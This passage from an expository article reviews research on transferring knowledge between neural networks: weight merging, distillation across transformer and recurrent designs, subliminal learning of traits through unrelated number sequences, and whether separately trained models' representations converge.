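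Some of the gain may not come from the larger model's knowledge. On a test of arithmetic word problems, the small model scored 0.6566 alone, 0.6808 after the researchers added random noise to its weights, and 0.7028 after the merge. Noise alone produced about half of the improvement on this test, but less than a fifth on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer*, used similar methods to add specialised skills to a general Qwen model. Their best merge with a model that ranks search results raised the general model's ranking score from 13.75 to 15.17, but noise also raised it, to 14.52. They suggest that merging works here because related Qwen models have compatible low-level structure. They did not merge models from unrelated families, so their results can't show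 whether models must be related for merging to work.

Attempts to merge models with different architectures add a step that works out which parts correspond. *Transport and Merge* (2026) matches the units of two different language models by how they respond to a small set of inputs, then uses the matches to combine the weights. It reports consistent improvements over the smaller model in specialised subjects and in languages with little training data. *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) merges networks that process data about linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. The merged networks kept on average 91% and 92% of the performance of their two differently designed parents, while the only earlier method that could merge such pairs kept 19% and 24%. This shows that merging doesn't always require a shared architecture, though these networks are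 usually far smaller than language models.

In *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to move skills from Qwen models to Llama models, which are made by a different company. They left the main weights unchanged and worked with adapters, small sets of extra weights that hold what fine-tuning has added. They trained a separate network to turn the Qwen adapters into changes to a Llama adapter, matching parts that play the same role in each model. The resulting Llama model averaged 71.38 on tests of extracting information from text, against 78.42 for Llama models fine-tuned directly on each task.

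That is a respectable result across two model families, but the translating network had to train on examples from the tasks, so some of Llama's skill may have come from those examples rather than from Qwen. The researchers observe that nearly all successful merging methods require models derived from the same pretrained model.

### What has to match

Frankle and colleagues' experiment is a nearly direct test of whether this kind of transfer requires resemblance to the brain. The two copies in each pair had the same architecture and learning rule, and both ran on digital hardware. Whether they could be merged depended on when they branched, which did not affect how much they resembled a brain. Resemblance to the brain therefore can't explain why some pairs could be merged and others couldn't. Exact copying also works perfectly for networks that are nothing like a brain.

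The matching hypothesis does much better, but two networks with the same design can still fail to merge. Weights in the same position must serve the same function in both networks, which people usually arrange by starting from the same trained model. In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues counted more than 3,000 published models fine-tuned from one version of BERT. Hanson expected common standards to make sharing easy, and among models like these they largely have. However, the standard was a set of trained weights, much more specific than the shared architecture he had in mind.

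A brain-like design would help here only if it made separate learners store the same knowledge in the same places. Human brains don't seem to do this, because no two people have the same neurons with the same connections. Merging emulations of two different people would therefore face a worse version of the ordering problem. Two copies of one emulation would start out identical, as would two copies of any other network.

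The result for exact copying should hold for any AGI whose knowledge is stored as numbers, because copying depends only on how that knowledge is stored. The merging results are less certain to carry over, because researchers have mostly tested fairly small models on narrow tasks and methods for aligning separately trained networks are still improving.

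## Training one system on another's outputs

Distillation trains one network, usually called the student, until its outputs resemble those of another, the teacher. The student keeps its own weights, so the two networks' parts don't have to correspond, as they do when weights are merged. Hinton and two colleagues set out the modern form of the method in 2015. Engineers mostly use it to make small, cheap versions of large models of the same kind. It can also transfer learning between models with different designs, and experiments that do this bear on whether two AGIs would have to be alike.

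### The training signal

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the model whose outputs are used for training is given "The cat sat on the" and assigns 70% to "mat", 20% to "sofa" and 10% to "moon". These probabilities hold more information than the word "mat" alone, because they also show that "sofa" is a more likely next word than "moon".

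The usual measure of the distance between the two models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(v)$ is the sender's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the receiver's, it is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose the receiver starts out with 50%, 25% and 25%:

| Token | Sender, $p$ | Receiver, $q$ | $p\ln(p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
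| sofa | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.045 |
| moon | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.092 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.099 |

The divergence is 0.099, and it would be zero if the two sets of probabilities were identical. Training reduces it by adjusting the scores from which the receiver's probabilities are computed. It pushes each score in proportion to $p - q$, which is +0.20 for "mat", −0.05 for "sofa" and −0.15 for "moon".

If a company releases only the text its model writes, the receiver has to train on words instead of probabilities. When the sender writes "mat", the push on the receiver's scores is +0.50 for "mat" and −0.25 each for "sofa" and "moon", so this example doesn't teach the receiver that "sofa" is more likely than "moon". But over thousands of samples, the sender writes "sofa" twice as often as "moon", and the average push is the same as with the full probabilities. The receiver can therefore learn the same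 thing from sampled text, but it needs many more examples.

Training one model to match another's token probabilities works across architectures as long as the models share a vocabulary, according to *OPRD* (2026), a paper on distilling internal states. Training on the other model's text doesn't require a shared vocabulary, because the receiving model can split the text into tokens in its own way. Neither method requires the models to have the same layers or matching units.

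The order of $p$ and $q$ matters. As written, the divergence is large when the receiver gives low probability to a token that has high probability under the sender. The reversed version, $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is large when the receiver gives high probability to tokens that have almost none under the sender. In the example, it is 0.117.

Engineers often use the reversed version in on-policy distillation, the method that Fu and colleagues applied to single problems. In this method the receiver writes the training text itself, because a model trained only on other people's good text gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

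### Turning a transformer into a recurrent model

The best-studied difference in design is between transformers and models with a running memory. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. Recurrent networks and related state-space models such as Mamba instead update a fixed-size memory as each token arrives. People can't keep a word-for-word record of a long text either, so these models are closer to the brain in this respect.

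Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, started with Pythia-1B, a transformer with about a billion weights that had trained on 300 billion tokens. When they distilled it directly into a Mamba model, the receiver's perplexity stayed above 100, against 13.86 for the sender. They then worked out a recipe with two stages:

1. They copied the transformer and replaced only its attention, using a simplified form that can run with a fixed-size memory. They trained the new part on 1 billion tokens until each layer's output resembled the sender's, and left the copied weights alone.
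2. They converted the simplified attention into a Mamba layer that at first computed the same thing. Then they trained nearly the whole model on 9 billion tokens of web text, with the actual next word as the target.

Training took about 33 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors and used about 3% as much data as the sender had trained on. The finished model does not use attention and has a perplexity of 14.01. Using all the data in the second stage gave a perplexity of 15.74, and using it all in the first gave 25.71.

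The receiver's score of 14.01 probably makes it look better than it is, because its second stage of training used only text from the same collection as the test, whereas the sender had trained on a much broader mixture. In a smaller version of the experiment, the receiver scored 24.18 and its sender 39.38 (lower is better), an advantage it can't have learned from the sender. The billion-weight receiver did worse than its sender on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scoring 32.74% to the sender's 42.07%. The missing word appears earlier in about 80% of these passages, so the test rewards exact recall, a known weakness of simplified attention. Training on ten times as much data had raised the receiver's score from 27.19%, but most of the gap remained.

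It is also debatable how much of this counts as distillation, because the receiver began with most of the sender's weights and the second stage did not use the sender's outputs. The procedure is closer to copying weights and replacing one component. The share of the gap closed has no clear meaning either, because a receiver built from the sender's parts has no score from before the transfer.

Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, made more use of outputs and used larger models, with 7 to 8 billion weights. They also copied the sender's weights, but replaced its attention with a mixture of xLSTM, a modern recurrent design, and attention to the latest 512 tokens. After matching internal states on 655 million tokens, they trained the Llama receiver on another 5 billion. The loss was based 90% on the actual next token and 10%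 on the sender's probabilities for its 256 likeliest tokens. Training on the sender's probabilities alone gave worse results, which the researchers think is because it tied the receiver too closely to the sender.

This receiver matched its sender on six tests of knowledge and language understanding. To convert models that follow instructions, the researchers trained separate specialists in mathematics, science, code and conversation, then averaged their weights. This worked reasonably well because the specialists shared a starting point, although the averaged model lost some of the science specialist's skill. The clearest remaining weakness was again recall, in tests that hide a fact in a long text.

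Other work suggests that such transfers take similar effort. *Thinking Slow, Fast* (2025) describes a three-stage process that used 8 billion tokens to turn each of two Llama models into a pure Mamba model. *Diffusion Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation for High-Resolution Image Generation* (Yao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing attention with Mamba in 24 of an image generator's 28 blocks. Small errors in the early layers grew as they passed through the later ones and made training unstable. The researchers therefore began by feeding each new layer the input that the sender's corresponding layer had received, and only later let the layers run on one another's outputs.

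The choice of recurrent design also matters. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) reports that an xLSTM receiver wrote better code on average than one using Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, when both had the same Qwen sender and training recipe.

### Receivers that start from random weights

A receiver that starts from random weights gives a cleaner test, because everything it gets from the sender has to come through training. In *Attention Bridge*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba models to imitate transformers that label photographs, using only part of the ImageNet collection. In one method, the receiver learned only from the sender's output probabilities. In the other, small translating networks, called the "bridge", connected the quantities that control what Mamba's memory stores and retrieves to the "keys" and "queries" that do similar jobs in attention. The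 researchers discarded the bridge after training.

The sender labels 72.2% of the test photographs correctly. With a tenth of the training photographs, the receivers did as follows:

| Training | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sender | 32.9% | – |
| Sender's output probabilities | 42.0% | 23% |
| With the bridge | 49.2% | 41% |

The bridge needed some similarity between the two systems. The receiver in the last row began with settings that made its memory behave much like simplified attention. When it began with Mamba's usual settings instead, the bridge reached only 43.1%, barely better than training on the outputs alone.

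With all of ImageNet, matching internals helped much less. Training on outputs brought the receiver to 74.56%, better than the sender. Using the bridge for the first 50 rounds of training raised this slightly, to 74.85%, but using it for all 300 lowered it to 71.34%. So a receiver with little data seems to benefit from imitating the sender's internals, while one with plenty of data does better if the imitation eventually stops.

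Results were similar for language models. A Mamba receiver had a perplexity of 54.4 after distilling on 2 billion tokens and 30.1 after 4 billion, against the sender's 28.2. On Wikipedia text, which it had not trained on, its perplexity was still 74.7, against the sender's 53.0. The extra data made up for most of the difference in design, but mainly on the kind of text used for the transfer.

Davey and Broman (2026) report a much less successful transfer in *SilverSpoon-KD*. The sender was GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI transformer with 124 million weights. The receiver had 96 million weights and followed the design of DeepSeek-V3, a far newer transformer that handles attention and word order differently. Each run in the table used about 2 billion tokens, and the run followed by ordinary training used about 2 billion more.

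| Receiver's training | Perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sender | 117.78 | 16.34% |
| Sender's probabilities | 127.14 | 6.02% |
| Sender's internal states and probabilities | 246.44 | 0.87% |
| Sender's probabilities, then ordinary training | 117.28 | 14.96% |
| The sender itself | 37.37 | 32.56% |

The best receiver closed about 0.6% of the gap in perplexity and got worse at LAMBADA, despite twice the training. Davey and Broman describe the transfer as feasible but delicate, although very little transferred by these measures.

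Davey and Broman also tried to train the receiver block by block. They gave each block the sender's internal state at one point and trained it to produce the sender's state at a later point, but the method gave no usable results. They explain that the DeepSeek-style blocks could not work with states in GPT-2's form. Yao and colleagues had succeeded with nearly the same method, but the other parts of their receiver were copied from the sender.

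The difference in design doesn't fully explain these results. When the receiver was a slimmer GPT-2, using the sender's probabilities alone still worsened perplexity, from 107.15 to 133.99. The best method for this pair reached 93.39, closing about 20% of the gap, but it relied on matching internal states, which had failed with the DeepSeek-style receiver. Davey and Broman ran each experiment only once, with small models and little data by current standards, so their results are weak evidence about what larger receivers could learn.

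None of these models is built like a brain, and a transformer and a Mamba model also differ from each other. Transfer between those two should be difficult under both the brain hypothesis and the matching hypothesis. That prediction looks too pessimistic for outputs, since Wang and colleagues' receivers learned well once they had enough data. It fits the results for internal states much better, because each success there depended on making the receiver compute somewhat like the sender.

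### Why a better sender may not help

A stronger sender doesn't always produce a stronger receiver. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that in pretraining the gains from distillation level off, or even reverse, as the sender gets larger or trains for longer. In November 2026, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, asked whether the receiver's design was part of the problem. They compared three receivers, each built on the same 12 layers with about 0.4 billion weights:

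- A plain transformer.
- A looped one, which passes each token through the same layers several times.
- A recurrent one, which feeds the final layer's state for the previous token back into every layer.

The senders were plain transformers with 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights. In pretraining, the plain receiver did best with the senders of 1.3 and 2.0 billion weights and slightly worse with the largest. The looped receivers showed the same reversal, but the recurrent one did not. The differences were tiny. The plain receiver's error rose from 0.871 to 0.873 bits per byte of text.

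The contrast was clearer in mathematics, where the researchers combined ordinary training, distillation on reference solutions and on-policy distillation. For each design they also trained a receiver on the same problems without a sender, which makes it possible to work out the share of the gap closed. With the largest sender, the results on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (competition problems) were:

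| Receiver | GSM8K without and with the sender | Share closed | MATH500 without and with the sender | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31.8% → 36.5% | 24% | 23.6% → 28.2% | 41% |
| Looped | 39.2% → 43.1% | 31% | 26.8% → 31.4% | 58% |
| Recurrent | 40.5% → 47.2% | 59% | 26.6% → 34.2% | 93% |
| Sender | 51.8% | – | 34.8% | – |

The plain receiver had the same design as the senders, apart from its size, yet it closed the smallest share of the gap on both tests. In points, it gained about as much as the looped receiver and less than the recurrent one. This is some evidence against a simple version of the matching hypothesis, at least for transfer through outputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that looping and recurrence help because they let a small model do more computation with the same weights, though they did not measure this directly. Their explanation does not require the brain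 hypothesis, even though the cortex also has many connections that run back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Recurrence also increased the compute needed for training, so the three receivers were not trained with equal compute.

The advantage was smaller when Huang and colleagues started with a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and converted it during distillation. With a sender of 7 billion weights, the recurrent version had the highest scores, but it closed 22% of the gap on GSM8K against 20% for the plain version. All these figures come from single runs, and a two-point difference on MATH500 is only ten problems. The results are good evidence that the receiver's design affects how much it can learn, but much weaker evidence that recurrence is the best design.

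### What outputs leave behind

A sender can pass on only what its outputs reveal on the prompts chosen for training. Two senders that gave identical probabilities on every training prompt would produce the same receiver from the same starting weights, however much they differed in other ways. An AGI with a rare skill would not pass it on this way unless the prompts happened to elicit it.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses this limit. Researchers first trained models to stop showing an ability, such as understanding Korean or doing multiplication and division. These models relearned the ability quickly with a little further training, which suggests that much of it was still in their weights. The researchers then distilled each treated model into a receiver with random weights. The receiver also lacked the ability but took substantially longer to relearn it, so most of what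 remained in the sender's weights had not transferred. Outputs can also carry more than a human reader would notice, since some traits transfer through data that seem unrelated to them.

The second limit is that a receiver can imitate the sender's answers without copying how the sender reaches them. DistilGPT-2, a distilled version of GPT-2, has six layers instead of twelve. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) points out that some important components in GPT-2's upper layers therefore have no direct counterpart in the smaller model. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) also treats distillation as restructuring a model's internal computation, and proposes a score for how well the two models' internals align.

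Wang and colleagues measured this kind of likeness in their image models by comparing the attention patterns of a Mamba receiver with those of a transformer. After training with the bridge, the patterns were much more alike from about the fourth layer onwards. They interpret this as a sign that the receiver recovered long-range connections that Mamba models usually lose in ordinary training. But on the full ImageNet dataset, the receiver that spent longest imitating the sender's internals had the lowest accuracy. A close internal likeness is therefore not necessary for good imitation and does not guarantee it.

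The method sometimes matters, for example when people have checked how the sender solves a problem and want the receiver to solve it the same way. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) tries to transfer the mechanism itself. The researchers took two Llama models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 1 billion, and paired the parts of their attention that keep track of objects in a story. They trained the smaller model to make its parts behave like their partners, and used unpaired parts as a control. Unlike training on outputs, this approach requires someone to work out which parts of the two networks correspond.

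## Traits passed on through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A model with a preference for owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists develops the same preference. A person could learn nothing about owls from the numbers, so the transfer seems to depend on something the two models have in common. The effect is a good test of the matching hypothesis because experimenters can make the models less alike in one respect at a time and measure how much of the preference still transfers.

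### The original experiment

Cloud and colleagues told a language model in its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, that it loved owls. They asked it to continue short sequences of numbers and threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

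*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Cloud and colleagues found it for only four animals with the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B.

Skills can transfer in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a model to count letters, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They had it answer ordinary questions, removed anything related to counting or spelling, and trained a fresh copy on the answers. The copy reached 59.8%, closing 48% of the gap.

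Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits when the sender and receiver came from different pretrained models. For example, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar failure between Qwen and OLMo, another family of open models, in both directions for three animals. The largest rise over the untrained receiver was 1.3 percentage points, and most scores fell.

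### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a very small network, where it is easier to explain. The network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no task. They trained a sender on the digits, then trained a receiver that started from the same random weights only to copy the sender's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The receiver learned to recognise digits without training on any images of digits.

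*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) traces this to the inner layers, which feed both sets of outputs. Copying the extra outputs changes those layers, which changes the digit outputs too. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) repeats the experiment and reports an average accuracy of 55%, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

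The theory behind this needs only one line. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the sender's weights, and let $J$ be a table of how much each output shifts when each weight moves slightly. If $\Delta$ is small, the sender's outputs differ from those of the receiver, which is still at the starting point, by $J\Delta$. One training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the receiver's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between the two movements is

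$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ \ge\ 0$$

Because a square cannot be negative, the receiver moves at least partly in the sender's direction unless their outputs are already identical. This is true whether the inputs are digits, noise or number sequences.

Suppose a network has two weights, and training moved the sender's by 3 and 1. The output that the receiver copies shifts by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the receiver's output differs from the sender's by 3 + 2 = 5. The receiver's step is proportional to 5 × (1, 2), or (5, 10). The overlap between this step and the sender's change is 3 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 25, which is 5 squared. If the preference for owls depends on the first weight, the receiver has picked up some of it by copying an unrelated output.

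The guarantee covers only the overall direction, so individual traits may not transfer. If the output shifted by −2 instead of +2 for the second weight, the receiver's second weight would move the wrong way, although the overlap would still be positive. The guarantee also holds only near the shared starting point. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained senders that moved different distances from that point. The receivers' accuracy rose with the senders' distance at first, then fell.

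Training on the extra outputs pulls the model only weakly toward better digit recognition over a full run. *Sustained Gradient Alignment* compared the direction of each training step on those outputs with the direction of the step that would have improved digit recognition. The average alignment was 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction, though it was positive on 78% of steps.

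The argument fails if the sender and receiver do not start from the same weights. $J$ and $\Delta$ then belong to different networks, in which weights in the same position have different functions, as in attempts to merge separately trained networks. The receiver's outputs also differ from the sender's for many reasons unrelated to owls.

Even when the sender and receiver share a starting point, a trait passes between them only if the sender's outputs reveal it. Zhang and Chen trained senders to confuse trousers with sandals in clothing images, then trained receivers to copy only the senders' digit outputs. A simple network with a narrow inner layer picked up about 41% of the confusion, but convolutional networks, a standard design for images, picked up almost none.

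### Changing one shared property at a time

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo separated the things that two copies of a model can share, such as initial weights and training data. They mostly used versions of Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million weights. Some versions shared their initial weights but read the pretraining text in a different order. Others were meant to differ only in their initial weights, but the researchers checked the published files and found that these versions had started from the same weights, so they trained new ones. They also used OLMo models with about a billion weights, some of which had trained on entirely different collections of text.

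They fine-tuned each sender to prefer an animal, had it write number sequences, and trained receivers on 10,000 of them. They measured the receiver's preference as the probability it gave to the animal's name after phrases such as "My ideal animal is the". Every receiver had a control, which trained in the same way on numbers from a model with no added preference. The researchers repeated this with many training settings and reported two measures:

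- The share of runs above every control counts the receivers whose preference was stronger than that of the best control for the same pair of models and the same animal, under any training setting.
- The gain is the receiver's probability of naming the animal minus that of its own control, in percentage points. The median covers only the runs that beat every control.

| Sender and receiver | Share of runs above every control | Median gain among those runs | Largest gain |
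|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initialisation, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initialisation, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
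| Different initialisation and text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other differences** | | | |
| Different size (Pythia with 160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, so none of these shared properties is necessary for it. Even 14% is far more than chance would produce. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 runs beat every control. When the researchers shuffled which runs counted as controls, 95% of the shuffles produced 229 or fewer such runs.

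But the size of the effect depends heavily on how similar the models are. Among the Pythia models, the median gain falls from 35.3 points to 1.9 when the initialisation changes. The matching hypothesis predicts a fall of this kind, but the brain hypothesis gives no reason for it, because all the Pythia models are equally unlike a brain.

The medians are hard to compare across the table, partly because they leave out failed runs. The Pythia rows also combine four animals, while the size and architecture rows cover only dogs, which transferred unusually well. For dogs alone, the median gain was 49.0 points between copies of one model, 10.4 with a shared initialisation and a different data order, and 5.6 when both differed. It was 1.9 between models of different sizes and 2.5 between models with different architectures.

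Averaging over all runs, including failures, gives a fairer comparison. For dogs, copies of one model averaged about 38 points higher than pairs that shared only an initialisation, which in turn averaged 7 or 8 points higher than pairs with different initialisations. Sharing the data order without the initialisation did not detectably change the average.

The researchers also retrained Pythia-160M with its original initialisation, data order and recipe, but on different hardware. Transfer between this rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders. Small numerical differences can build up over a training run, so two models with the same design and training plan can still end up much less alike than two copies of one model.

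The pattern is weaker in OLMo. Copies of one model still did best, by about 8 to 9 points on average, but sharing an initialisation gave no detectable advantage over sharing nothing. Training on different text may push models further apart than training on the same text in a different order, and so erase the benefit of a shared initialisation. The OLMo tests used only elephants and a few models, so they can't settle this.

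Results from larger models support the same conclusion. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained two receivers, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, on the same million number sequences generated by a Qwen model that had a strong preference for cats. The Qwen receiver named cats as its favourite in 57–80% of its answers. The Llama receiver did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Earlier experiments with far fewer sequences could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Llama.

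*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) offers some evidence about why traits don't pass between unlike models. The receiving models wrote lists of invented words or numbers and learned only from a judge model's scores. When the judge was the receiver's own base model with an added preference for an animal, the preference reached the receiver in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, animals and other settings, though the shifts were very small. Judges from another model family also gave scores that reflected the animal they preferred, but they favored different strings, and the researchers detected no transfer. Each model seems to have its own associations between animals and meaningless strings, and the receiver can use the judge's associations only if its own are similar.

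### Good senders and good receivers

Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, but transfer often isn't, so similarity does not explain all of the variation. Tang and colleagues found that swapping the sender and receiver could change the result a great deal. In the tests with dogs, three Pythia versions each transferred more to the original Pythia-160M than to one another. Among the OLMo models trained on different text, one transferred strongly to both of the others, and another received strongly from both of the others.

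The abilities to send and receive traits also develop at different times. Tang and colleagues paired snapshots of a model from different points in its pretraining, and one from about 60% of the way through was a better sender than receiver. Across 13 sets of Pythia snapshots, multiplying a sender score by a receiver score, with a correction for how close together the two snapshots were, accounted for 95–98% of the variation in transfer.

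Two models can look less compatible than they are if the receiving model is hard to influence. Llama may be an example, since Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Some of the gap between Feng and colleagues' Qwen and Llama receivers may therefore come from Llama being hard to influence, rather than from its differences from Qwen.

Whether a trait transfers also depends on how the receiver trains. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would best explain a set of number sequences. They could recover the sender's preference even from sequences that had failed to change the receiver. When they changed how the receivers trained, some models that had shown no effect began to show one. So a failed transfer doesn't prove the data lacked the trait.

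### When the signal is less hidden

Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, using the sender's probabilities for every possible next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. In 13 of the 30, the receiver picked up more of the preference than it did from a sender built on its own base model.

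Those probabilities include one for the word "bear", so the signal is related to the trait. When the signal was limited to the sender's ten most likely words at each point, removing animal names sharply reduced the transfer between copies of Pythia-160M and left almost none from Pythia-160M to the version with 410 million weights. Similarity between the models seems to matter most when the signal has no meaning that both already share.

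Feng and colleagues describe a similar result with ordinary writing. A preference, such as one for Catholicism, passed between model families through answers to everyday questions, even after filters had removed any mention of it. Follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in the text. In one set of answers, about one in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence".

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

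Most of these experiments used low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, which trains only a small adapter whose rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. In June 2026 Nief and colleagues argued that this method produces subliminal learning. In their tests the effect peaked at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. Wolves appeared in 50.4% of one Qwen receiver's answers when the system prompt matched the one from its training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

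Feng and colleagues replied in November that the peak came from using one learning rate, the size of each training step, for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. Full fine-tuning needed far more data. After training on 25,800 sequences, a receiver with the lowest rank named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues got some transfer from full fine-tuning with 10,000 sequences by using a simpler training algorithm, but the algorithm also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

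These replies show that the effect doesn't require low-rank fine-tuning, but Nief and colleagues were right that it is sensitive to the training method. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer. When they instead chose the rates that made the model best at predicting new number sequences, the preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank. The effect sizes in Tang and colleagues' table may be just as sensitive, because those receivers were all trained with low-rank fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues tried full fine-tuning on number sequences only between copies of one model, so their results don't show whether the gap between similar and dissimilar models would be as large with that method.

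## Translating internal states from one model to another

Subliminal learning works best between models that start out alike, because its signal is meaningless to a network with different associations. Similarly, one model can't use another's internal states until someone builds a translator. Building a translator is easier if separately trained networks organise what they know in similar ways.

### Whether different networks encode the world alike

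In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. This should happen whatever their architecture or training data, even if one network processes images and the other text. If the hypothesis is right, the sending and receiving models' representations will become more alike as the models improve, with no need for common standards or a brain-like design.

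Two networks' states are hard to compare directly, for the same reasons that their weights are hard to merge. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and check whether inputs that produce similar states in one also produce similar states in the other. Neuroscientists use similar measures to compare models with brains.

A common global measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses every pair of inputs. For inputs $i$ and $j$, take the network's two patterns of activity, subtract the network's average pattern from each, multiply them number by number and add up the products. The result, $K_{ij}$, is large when the two inputs produce similar patterns. The other network gives its own table of values, $L_{ij}$, and the simplest version of CKA measures how well the two tables line up:

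$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

It is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure. For each input $i$, list the $k$ inputs with the closest patterns in network $X$, do the same in network $Y$, and count how many appear on both lists. With $n$ inputs, the score is

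$$S(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the two lists. Suppose that two very simple networks represent each of five words by a single number, and that $k$ is 2:

| Word | Number in X | Number in Y | Nearest two in X | Nearest two in Y | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 5 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | cat, horse | horse, cat | 2 |
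| horse | 3 | 0 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| car | 10 | 80 | bus, horse | bus, cat | 1 |
| bus | 11 | 50 | car, horse | car, cat | 1 |

The lists share 8 of 10 entries, so the score is 0.8. It does not reflect that "car" and "bus" are 1 apart in X and 30 apart in Y. Unrelated networks would on average share a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours by chance. That is 0.5 in this example but less than 0.01 with 1,024 inputs and $k = 10$.

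Huh and colleagues reported convergence on both kinds of measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger models can score higher without being more alike. First, even two sets of random numbers have a CKA above zero, and it rises as the networks get wider relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have many more chances of a high score by luck.

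To correct for both effects, they shuffled the inputs so that, for example, each picture went with the wrong caption, and then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they had a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated networks exceed only 5% of the time. For a raw score $s$, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

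A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20, and any score below the threshold becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45 and the steady rise with model size disappeared. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Video models showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to which, but not on one overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one because networks with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours.

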